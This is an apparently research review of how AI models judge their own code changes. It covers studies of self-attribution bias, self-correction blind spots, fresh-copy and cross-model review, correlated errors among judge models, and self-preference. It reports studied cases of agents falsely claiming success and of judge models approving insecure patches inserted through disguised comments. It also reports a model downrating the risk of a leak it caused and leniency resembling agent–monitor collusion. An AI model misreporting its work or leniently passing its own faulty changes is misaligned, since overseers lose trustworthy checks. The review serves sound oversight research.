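Tests seldom cover everything a change can affect, so teams usually have a model read the change as well. An agent that reads its own change may judge it too leniently. Some of this leniency could come from the conversation and the rest from the weights, which a fresh copy shares.

Suppose an agent approves 60% of its bad edits in the session in which it made them, a fresh copy approves 45%, and an equally capable model from another developer approves 40%. The conversation then accounts for 15 percentage points and the shared weights for 5, while any equally capable model would miss the remaining 40. A fresh session is easy to start, but it could remove only the 15 points that come from the conversation. Each experiment below measures part of this breakdown.

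### The same patch as the model's own turn or a user's

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models judge the same actions in three formats. In the baseline format, the user presents the action, such as a code patch, in the first message of a new conversation, usually without naming an author. In the previous-turn format, the action appears earlier in the conversation as the model's own output, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model writes the action and the rating in one reply. The action is identical in all three formats, so its quality and style cannot explain a difference in the ratings. Self-preference, where a model favours outputs like its own, is a separate effect.

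In the main coding test, models wrote patches for real bugs from SWE-bench and rated each patch for correctness on a ten-point scale. The benchmark's tests determined which patches were correct. To get enough wrong patches, the researchers chose bugs that an older model, Llama 70B, had failed to fix.

They measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones with a statistic called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. GPT-5's ratings of its own patches gave these results:

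| Where GPT-5 rated its own patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
| Next turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
| Same reply as the patch | 0.89 |

When GPT-5 gave its rating in the same reply, it rated a wrong patch above a correct one about 11 times in 100, compared with once in 100 in a new conversation. The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for wrong patches than for correct ones. An equal rise would have left the order of the patches, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Correct patches may have had less room to rise, but either way a gate that uses these ratings is worse at stopping wrong patches.

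Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated the same GPT-5 patches in formats that presented them as its own work. So the format alone does not cause the leniency; the model has to have written the patch. This can mislead a developer who tests a self-review prompt on a fixed collection of other people's patches, because the leniency won't appear until the agent reviews its own work.

The effect on safety judgements was sometimes larger. The researchers added comments to code that asked for insecure code and were disguised as notes from the maintainers. They kept the patches in which a model had obeyed. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking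 it. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Khullar and colleagues note that such leniency resembles collusion between an agent and its monitor, though it requires no intent to collude.

Telling a model in a new conversation that it wrote the patch had little effect. Its average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Changing Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget also had no consistent effect on the bias.

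Labels may matter more for other kinds of work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labeling an output as the judge's own raised the average score Claude Opus 4.7 gave by 0.275 points and the average DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave by 0.443. A prompt for a fresh copy can avoid this risk by leaving out who wrote the change.

According to an online post about *Self-Attribution Bias* by its authors, models in the baseline format, a new conversation, showed minimal extra leniency toward their own patches compared with patches by other models. A reader of the post pointed out that, in the same data, almost all the judges gave GPT-5's patches lower average scores than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. If average ratings are that poor a guide to quality, they could also hide some remaining leniency.

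Not every model shows the bias, either. When told that an essay it hadn't written was its own, Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points more lenient on average, while Gemma 3 27B was 2.42 points harsher. The coding tests used short conversations, so they don't show what happens after hours of work, or after an agent has replaced its early history with a summary.

### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a related effect by moving a mistake instead of a whole patch. A user asks for 1 + 1, and the answer "3" appears either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Many models correct the user but leave the same mistake alone in their own reply. Tsui measures the gap as

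blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

On very easy questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the user had made the error and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%. Its average blind spot was 41.4% with two harder sets of mathematics problems included. The average for 14 open models not trained to reason at length was 64.5%.

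These models could fix the errors, since they fixed the same ones in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, since the typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no "wait" or "however" that introduces a correction. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 worked solutions with many corrections cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had either a small blind spot or a negative one, where they corrected errors in their own replies more often than errors in a user's message.

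That may not conflict with the finding that extra reasoning does not reduce self-attribution bias, because the two experiments tested different things. Tsui tested whether a model recovers from an error while it is still writing an answer, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge finished work. Training a model to backtrack halfway through a solution may not stop it from overrating the result.

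Tsui also did not tell the models to look for errors. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a false claim into a model's reasoning and told the model to check its work. In the other conditions, they also copied the claim, word for word, into a user's message, a tool's output or a note in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 settings, the share of cases in which the model named and rejected the claim was 23 to 93 percentage points higher with the copy. Claude Sonnet 4's rate on arithmetic problems, for example, rose from 53.3% to 93.3%.

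A control test helps explain why. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points, so repetition alone isn't enough. Warnings did not help either. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim in 16.7% of cases with the ordinary instruction, but in only 3.3% when the prompt warned that its earlier thoughts might contain errors.

The gains are probably larger than an agent would get in practice. Each setting used only 30 problems, all chosen because the model had failed to correct the false claim unprompted. Models that already caught most errors gained little. Final answers hardly improved, because the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim. A reviewer that does this has still failed, because a gate can act only on the faults a reviewer reports.

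### A gain that shrank when its author checked the data

Teams that use fresh copies, such as the Claude Code team, usually have them review a whole piece of work. Song's experiments with planted errors come closer to this practice. They mainly test two of the four kinds of reviewer independence that Song distinguishes: not having seen the conversation, and running on a different model.

The first paper, *Cross-Context Review*, kept to one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and had it review the 30 pieces of work in four ways. The table gives the F1 for each run, in per cent:

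| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 25.7 | 28.6 | excluded | 27.1 |
| Same session, second review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |
| Fresh copy, given the work and the original request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| Fresh copy, given only the work | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |

The paper's first version tested only run 1, where the fresh copy led same-session review by 11.5 points (p = 0.008). It also wrongly stated that the ranking held in all three runs. Song later audited the records and corrected the paper. In run 3 of the same-session reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced these findings and excluded the run.

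Without that run, the fresh copy's lead is 28.6% to 27.1%, with p = 0.26. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four. The excluded run scored only 19.4%, and including it would make the lead significant, at p = 0.043. Excluding data of doubtful origin was reasonable, but the conclusion depends on that exclusion.

The one result that held up in the audit was that a fresh copy did better than a second review in the same session (28.6% vs. 21.7%, p = 0.004). The session may not be the only cause, because the prompt for the second review told the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. The model may therefore have left out planted errors it had already reported.

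The fresh copy scored 23.8% when given the user's original request and 28.6% without it, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.057). This is weak evidence against passing on the request, because a reader could notice most of the planted errors without knowing what the user had asked for. A reviewer needs the request to notice well-made changes that don't do what the user wanted.

### One fresh copy and one different model

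The October 2026 paper *When Does a Second Model Help?* added reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash of the same work, for a total of 900 sessions. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 at 32.3%, but its lead over the fresh copy of Claude was not significant. Flash, the cheapest model, scored 24.0%, lower than Claude scored when reviewing its own work in the same session.

Song then compared pairs of reviews by counting the planted errors that at least one of the two found. One GPT-5.4 session failed, so the comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews leaves out one piece of work:

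| Comparison | Pair of reviews | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 pieces | Two fresh copies of Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| All 30 pieces | One fresh copy and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| 29 pieces | Two by GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| 29 pieces | One fresh copy and GPT-5.4 | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found 14.0 percentage points more errors than two fresh copies, with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 22.0. It found only 4.1 points more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, with an interval of −2.1 to 10.3, so chance could explain that difference.

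A second model can help by noticing different errors or by being better at finding errors in general. For example, there might be 100 errors, of which every fresh copy finds the easiest 40 and a stronger model finds the easiest 60. Pairing a copy with the stronger model raises the total from 40 to 60, but the copy finds nothing that the stronger model missed, so two reviews by the stronger model would do just as well.

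Song's results lie between that example and a pure benefit from difference. Replacing both copies with GPT-5.4 gives about ten of the fourteen points, and mixing the models gives the other four. GPT-5.4 was the only strong outside model in the experiment and reviewed only Claude's work, so the results can't show whether it helped because it was different from Claude or because it was a better reviewer.

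Song also compared which errors each review found, measuring overlap as the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number at least one found. The overlap averaged 52% between two fresh copies and was 60% between a fresh copy and a same-session review, so there is no sign that a new session led Claude to find different errors. A fresh copy's overlap was 46% with GPT-5.4 and 37% with Gemini Flash, though differences in how many errors each reviewer finds can also lower the overlap.

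The results also varied by type of work. On code, the fresh copy of Claude had an F1 of 40.7% and GPT-5.4 had 37.2%. On technical documents, the fresh copy had 24.5% and GPT-5.4 had 42.1%. Song did not test these differences for significance, and each type had only ten examples.

All of this comes from preprints by one author, Song, which share the same 30 pieces of work. Claude wrote the work, planted the errors and wrote the analysis scripts, and nobody independent checked the list of errors or the program that matched findings to them. That program gives credit for pointing to the right line even if the complaint is wrong. It also compares keywords with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of the 30 fresh-copy reviews in run 1 were in English, so it may have undercounted their findings. Song has no raw output from the Claude reviews and no record of which folder GPT-5.4 could read during its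 reviews.

The comparison of pairs also uses run 1, in which the fresh copy found 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the other runs. Across all combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7% of the errors and the pairs of fresh copies found 30.0–42.7%. The mixed pairs therefore have an advantage with or without run 1, but the size of that advantage depends on it.

### Why the results differ

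Khullar and colleagues found that a model was a clearly better judge of its own patches in a new conversation, while Song found almost no benefit from a fresh session. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

In Song's study, Claude planted the errors later, in separate sessions, so the original conversation contained no reasoning in their favour. That conversation may have contained the correct version, which would have helped the same-session reviewer. In Khullar and colleagues' coding test, the model had made the mistakes while doing the work, and its ratings rose most for the patches that contained them.

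The same-session reviews may also have been more like fresh-session reviews than their name suggests. According to Song's script, the request for a review included the work in a new user message. In experiments by Tsui and by Chen, Su and colleagues, just moving an error into a user's message made models much more likely to correct it. Both of Song's conditions had this advantage if the script matches what Claude received, but Song did not record the prompts actually sent.

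The tasks also differed. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating or a decision, while Song told the reviewer to find and list any errors. Claude listed an average of 5.6 findings in the same session and 4.5 in a fresh one. A model could list as many real faults in its own work and still rate it too highly.

Song's experiment could have missed a modest benefit from a fresh session. The fresh copy's F1 varied by 13.5 points between runs, much more than the few points a fresh session might add.

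An agent deciding whether to keep its own edit is closer to the situation Khullar and colleagues tested, because any mistakes are its own and it has to give a verdict. Their results are a good reason to make that decision in a new conversation. They don't show that a fresh copy of the agent will find more faults when asked to list them, and Song's results give little reason to expect that it will.

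### What a fresh copy still misses

A judge can be free of leniency and still approve many bad changes. Besides planting errors, Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made on their own and failed to correct. When a user's message presented these mistakes to the models that had made them, the models corrected only 4.3–10.8%, so moving a mistake out of the model's own turn was usually not enough to get it corrected. These models have seven or eight billion weights, and many of the problems were very hard, so a current model would probably do better.

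Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested recent models in fresh sessions. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed SWE-bench's own tests, but stronger tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 of them were wrong. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. The table shows the share of wrong patches they accepted:

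| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The difference between low and high effort was statistically supported for Opus and Haiku. So more effort can help a fresh copy find faults, even though extra reasoning did not reliably reduce self-attribution bias. False alarms were much less common than misses. Across all settings, including medium effort, the reviewers rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews.

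These patches are harder to judge than those on which GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.99, because each one had already passed a set of tests. Some of the misses are also debatable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stronger test checks. The patches came from various agents, so the experiment doesn't measure leniency toward a model's own work, but it does show that a fresh session can still accept about half of the plausible but wrong patches.

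### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would use mistakes that agents really make. Two models of similar ability, A and B, would each edit code in long working sessions, and tests that neither model had seen would determine which edits were bad. Each author would then judge its edits in four ways:

1. It answers a follow-up question in the session in which it made the edit.
2. It stays in that session, but a user's message presents the edit again as a proposal from an unnamed source.
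3. A fresh copy sees the edit and the user's original request.
4. A fresh copy sees only the edit.

Every judge would give a verdict and a list of faults, in the same language. If the author approved more bad edits in the first condition than in the second, that would mean the edit's position in the conversation matters. If it approved more in the second than in the third, that would mean the earlier reasoning matters. Equal approval rates in the first three conditions would suggest that a fresh session brings little benefit in long sessions.

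To measure the leniency that remains in a fresh copy, fresh sessions of both models would judge the edits by both authors. A reader of the *Self-Attribution Bias* post suggested a comparison of this kind. Let m(A, B) be the share of B's bad edits that A approves. The extra leniency of models toward their own edits is then

½ [m(A, A) + m(B, B)] − ½ [m(A, B) + m(B, A)].

Suppose A approves 30% of its own bad edits and 20% of B's, while B approves 50% of its own and 40% of A's. On average, the models approve 40% of their own bad edits and 30% of each other's, a difference of 10 points. Each model appears once as reviewer and once as author in both averages, so general differences in reviewing skill or in how hard each author's mistakes are to spot cancel out. The same design would separate the effect of the reviewer's capability from the effect of using a different model in Song's results,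 because Claude would also review GPT's work. It would not show whether the 10 points in the example came from favouritism or from gaps in knowledge that an author shares with its copy.

The experiment doesn't need to be very large. If only the fresh copy objects to 15% of the bad edits, and only the same-session review objects to another 5%, a test with about 150 independent bad edits would detect this 10-point difference about 80% of the time. Song's 150 planted errors are too few by this standard because they aren't independent, with five coming from each of 30 pieces of work.

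## How far copies and different models share the same mistakes

A copy might approve its author's bad edits because it shares the author's mistakes, as well as because it is lenient. Suppose a model wrongly believes that a library function returns a time in seconds, when it actually returns milliseconds. The model will write code that assumes seconds, and a fresh copy will probably think the code is correct, even if it isn't lenient. A fault that both the author and the judge miss is a shared blind spot. A model from another developer might know the correct unit, or it might have learned the same mistake from the same web page.

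### What an agent cannot tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes blind spots mathematically. An agent receives a stimulus s, such as a prompt that contains a patch. Its perception P turns s into a percept P(s), and a second function E turns the percept into the reply E(P(s)). The stimulus can therefore affect the reply only through the percept. If P(s₁) = P(s₂), the agent can't tell the two stimuli apart, and they belong to the same group. Every stimulus belongs to exactly one group, so the groups form a partition.

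One of Mahran's examples uses twenty worked solutions. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. A judge that reads only the final answer sorts them into ten groups of two, each with one valid and one flawed solution.

Mahran proves that an agent's reports about itself can't reveal a difference between stimuli that give it the same percept. Any such report is a reply, so it is some function g of the percept. If P(s₁) = P(s₂), then g(P(s₁)) = g(P(s₂)), and the agent gives the same report for both stimuli. The judge that reads only answers will therefore report the same confidence in a flawed solution as in the valid one with the same answer.

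Adding a judge to a panel lets the panel make new distinctions only if that judge can tell apart some pair of solutions that none of the others can. If the first judge reads only answers, a second judge that does the same adds nothing. A judge that reads only the reasoning can't check any answers, but together with the first judge it can tell all twenty solutions apart.

The theorem about self-reports applies only to stimuli that the agent sees separately. A prompt that shows two versions of an edit side by side is a third stimulus, so a copy might notice a difference that it would miss if it saw only one version. Tools can also help, because a copy that runs two patches receives different text if one crashes and the other doesn't. The conversation is part of the stimulus too, so a fresh copy may be able to tell apart two edits that looked the same to the original agent after hours of work.

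The most important limit comes from Mahran's definition of "perceive", under which an agent that can repeat any input word for word can distinguish all inputs. Language models can usually quote a short patch exactly, so the theorem rules out very little for them. Mahran accepts this and classes such a system's mistakes as failures of competence. The copy in the milliseconds example can read the code but draws the wrong conclusion from it. The partition model explains why asking a judge about its blind spots may not reveal them, but only measurement can show how many two judges share.

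### How many votes a panel is worth

Suppose k judges vote, and r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. If every judge's errors have variance v, the variance of the panel's average error is

v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

For n independent judges, it would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

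n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same household or town tend to give similar answers. As the panel grows, n approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand judges count as about 2.5 independent votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two sets of 1,000 items, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On a third set, they chose the better of two explanations for a pair of observations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority choice counted as correct.

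| | Sentences, set 1 | Sentences, set 2 | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of the models' errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes, ten human labels | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
| Accuracy of the models' majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted majority accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

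On the first set, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy hardly helped. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

Kohli estimates that items on which people disagreed account for only 7–14% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy on the first set. But different items may be hard for language models, and some of those may be hard for many models, much as up to eight of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed on the same input.

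The human figures suggest people's errors overlap much less. If ten labels are worth 4.0–5.8 votes, the correlation between two people's errors is about 0.08–0.16. However, the dataset doesn't record who gave which label, so Kohli estimated these figures by drawing ten labels at random for each item.

The comparison also favours people, because the human majority determines what counts as correct. If 70 of 100 people misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading becomes the right answer, and all the models that read the sentence correctly appear to make the same error. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80 people agreed.

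### The same model, its siblings and its rivals

Choosing judges from different developers made their errors only slightly less correlated. The errors of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of 0.437, and those of two Llama 4 models had a correlation of 0.435, while pairs from different developers averaged 0.389. The three pairs with the highest correlations each combined models from different developers, and the highest was 0.603, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two same-developer pairs are too few to be conclusive, and the difference between same-developer and cross-developer pairs was larger, at 0.109, when the models judged which of two answers was better.

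None of those pairs consists of copies of one model. The best evidence on copies comes from *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study of product labels at Amazon. The study gave 12,726 product descriptions to seven models from seven developers. Each model decided whether a description confirmed, contradicted or left open a stated fact, such as a silver finish. Each did this with three different prompts, which made 21 judges.

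The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Each family had only one model, so the 0.53 is for judges that used the same model with different prompts. This is the closest figure here to the overlap between an agent and a fresh copy, although copies with the same prompt would probably overlap more. Over all pairs the correlation was 0.36, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Three models with one prompt each had an average accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

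Unlike Kohli's panels, this one clearly beat its best member, 95.2% to 92.1%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the product labels depended partly on the panel. A program had generated each product description to match an intended label. The researchers accepted that label if the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of the products, and had experts decide the rest.

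A mistake that the program and most of the judges shared therefore counted as correct. An expert checked 400 of the accepted labels and found 12 wrong, all in cases where the judges had disagreed among themselves. From this audit, Scarinci and colleagues estimated that 2.37% of the accepted labels were wrong. At that rate, the panel would have made about 270 mistakes beyond the 630 included in its accuracy figure. Most judges shared these hidden mistakes, so the true overlap in their errors may well be higher than 0.34 and 0.53.

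### Two judges who each miss a fifth of bad changes

The effective number of votes describes a panel's average, but a gate that holds back a change whenever either judge objects depends on how often both miss the same fault. If each judge misses a share m of the bad changes, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

m² + r × m(1 − m).

For m = 20%, this is 4% + r × 16%:

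| Second judge | Correlation | Bad changes that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| A judge whose misses are unrelated | 0 | 4.0% |
| A different model | 0.34 | 9.4% |
| The same model with another prompt | 0.53 | 12.5% |
| A judge that misses exactly the same changes | 1 | 20.0% |

A second judge using the same model would catch 7.5 of the 20 points that the first judge missed, and one using a different model would catch 10.6. Most of the benefit comes from adding a second judge, but a different model would let a quarter fewer bad changes through than the same model would.

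The same arithmetic shows that, at these correlations, the different model could miss about 31% of the bad changes and still do as well in combination with the first judge as a copy that missed 20%. If the different model missed half of them, the copy would be the better choice.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the correlations come from labelling products, not reviewing code. The correlations also cover every kind of labelling error, while the example needs the correlation among misses alone. Kohli warns that the overlap may differ in code review. The correlation between two models can also change with the evidence they see, because judges that look at different evidence can make less similar errors.

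### Do stronger models make more similar mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. According to Kohli, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. The 60% figure suggests that models' mistakes often have a common cause, but it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, which is what matters for a gate that can only accept or reject.

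More capable models may share more of their mistakes. Mahran cites Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which found that leading models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a judge gives higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble its own. Kohli's data fit the first finding. A panel of the most accurate judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, while seven judges with the average correlation would have been worth about 2.09.

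Some of this increase may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong on 3 of 100 questions, two models that answer every question correctly will both be marked wrong on those three, and the correlation between their errors will be 1. Weaker models also make many real mistakes on different questions, which hides this effect. Hard questions can have a similar effect, since they are the ones that capable models still get wrong.

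A stronger pair of judges can let fewer bad changes through even when their mistakes are more correlated. Two judges that each miss 10% of bad changes, with a correlation of 0.53, together miss 5.8%. Two weaker judges that each miss 20%, with a correlation of 0.34, together miss 9.4%. As models improve, fewer faults should get through, but adding a second model may help less. Approval from two strong judges is also weaker evidence than their individual records suggest.

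### Does a model favour its own work?

Self-preference, in which a model favours outputs like its own more than they deserve, is a different problem from a shared blind spot. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models could recognise their own summaries of news articles and tended to prefer them. The better a model was at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them.

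A model's preference for its own work is not a bias if that work really is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks whose answers a program could check. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of the time those answers were better. Harmful preference, where a model favors its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on problems where the model did badly.

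To separate bias from quality, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the twenty models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, twice, with the order reversed the second time. Its bias was

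share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times − share in which it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

Of the twenty models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest bias toward itself (0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest against itself (0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229). The average bias was only about 0.02. A model's bias had no clear link to the quality of its answers.

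The measure has some weaknesses. The two scoring models agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.66). Four of the twenty judges performed close to chance even when one answer was clearly better, so their bias figures mean little. The subtraction also doesn't remove a general preference, such as one for short answers, if the model's own answers are unusually short. This last weakness hardly matters for a gate, because a copy that prefers the author's style will favour the author's edits whether or not it recognises them.

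Other studies found a more consistent bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and every one favoured its own, including those whose answers were among the weakest. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. Part of that gap arises because the other models also moved their own answers up, which pushed the rest down. If all eight had the same bias, correcting for this would leave about 1.07 places. Some of the remainder may come from mistakes that a model makes both when answering and when judging. For example, a model that is wrong about a drug will include the error in its answer, then rank that answer highly because it makes the same error as a judge.

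*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and found signs that the preference extends to related models. In 9 of 12 pairings among models based on Qwen, the judge favoured the other model. This is weak evidence, because if each pairing were a coin toss, 9 or more of the 12 would come out that way about one time in 14.

### A control for poor judgement

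A model that can't solve a problem may pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much of the measured self-preference this explains. They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative, and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse. If the judge picks the replacement as often as it picked its own answer, it isn't favouring itself.

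Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference found with earlier methods exceeded this control. The summary tests from 2024 showed no excess. On one set of news articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summary a 49% chance of being better, about 18 percentage points lower than the chance it gave other models' inferior summaries.

Some bias remained, often in the larger models. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own programs that had failed their tests over better ones with an average probability of 25.8%, compared with 15.5% for other models' failed programs. That is a real difference, but it is based on only 45 programs, and the models in this study are now old.

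The control is good evidence that most of the measured self-preference is not favouritism, but it is weaker support for using a copy as judge. Roytburg and colleagues examined comparisons where the judge had itself produced the worse answer, and it often judged these badly, no matter who had written the answer it was shown. A copy that reviews its author's mistakes is always in that position. Replacing the author's name or rewording the edit wouldn't help much, but using a judge that can solve the problem might.

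Self-preference also matters less in a self-editing loop than when a judge compares different models' work. If the same model wrote both the old and the new version of a tool, a copy's bias toward its own work should not favour either. The bias could do more harm when the agent proposes to replace code that a person or another model wrote. To reduce it, Yang and colleagues had the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five verdicts. This reduced the bias of four strongly self-preferring models by an average of 31.5%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

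### Data that would settle the size of the overlap

None of these studies measured how often two judges miss the same faults in changes that agents make to themselves or to real code. Teams that run several reviewers on every change already produce much of the data needed to measure this. They would need to record each reviewer's verdict separately, because a combined verdict doesn't show which reviewers missed a fault.

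Two fresh copies of the agent that wrote the changes and a model from another developer would each accept or reject every change in a random sample, with equal effort and the same information. Adding a different model from the agent's own developer would show whether changing the model is enough to reduce shared mistakes or whether the developer must change too. The reviewers must have no part in deciding which changes were bad, or their shared mistakes would count as correct, as some did in the product labels. People who hadn't seen the reviews could write tests afterwards to decide which changes were bad.

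The team could then count the bad changes that got past both copies and compare them with those that got past one copy and the outsider. If the true shares were 12.5% and 9.4%, the team would need roughly 850 independent bad changes to have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a fault rate of 5.6%, they would have to sample about 15,000 changes. Anthropic's main code base receives that many in half a day, but testing each one thoroughly enough to know whether it was bad would take far longer.

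A smaller first study could have other developers' models review the 55 wrong patches that Shen, Zhang and Wang gave to three Claude models. This sample is too small to detect a difference of three points, but it could reveal a very large one. Sorting the misses by cause would also help, because a different model may be more likely to correct a false belief about a library than a misreading of an ambiguous request.

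## Whether the judge needs to be better or to see more

Two judges can miss the same bad change because they reason in similar ways, or because neither has the evidence that would reveal it. Suppose an airline's agent tells a customer that it has changed their booking, but the change never reached the database. A judge that reads only the conversation will probably call it a success, whichever company trained the judge, while a much weaker judge that looks up the booking will catch the error.

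Evidence inside the agent's account is anything the agent wrote or passed on, such as its summary, the conversation and the files it changed. Evidence outside the account comes from something the agent did not write, such as the booking database, a count of new customers or a published rule.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that claimed success when the system's state showed they had failed. In simulated airline and retail customer service, nearly half of all failures involved such a claim. In a telecom setting where a simulated user could check the state independently, 3% did. Advani then had five models judge from the record whether the agent had finished its task. No combination of model and prompt reached an AUROC above 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5, because the judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success.

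The record did contain useful evidence, though. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, trained on labelled examples, reached 0.83 on new tasks. The judges had therefore misread some of the evidence, and a better judge could have done more with it.

### Errors that a better judge can't remove

Let e be all the evidence in front of a judge, and let q(e) be the share of changes with that evidence that are bad. The judge can't tell these changes apart, so at best it keeps them all if q(e) is below one half and rejects them all otherwise. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore

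floor = average of min(q(e), 1 − q(e)).

A real judge makes these errors plus any that come from misreading the evidence. A better judge can remove only the errors from misreading, while new evidence can reduce the others.

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes. The files alone show that 40 are clearly good and 20 clearly bad. The other 40 look alike, but 24 of them are good and 16 are bad. The best possible judge of the files keeps all 40 lookalikes and makes 16 errors. If a fresh copy of the agent makes 22 errors, replacing it with the best possible judge prevents 6 errors. Giving the copy a measurement that separates the good lookalikes from the bad ones could prevent 16.

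### Three gates for one sign-up page

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (July 2026), Park and Choi had an agent edit a website's sign-up pages to attract more sign-ups. A program simulated the visitors and used four properties of the site to calculate how many would sign up: whether it had a clear button, how much data the page loaded, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The program ran on a network the agent could not reach. Before each run, Park and Choi checked that the agent's side could not fetch a secret string from it.

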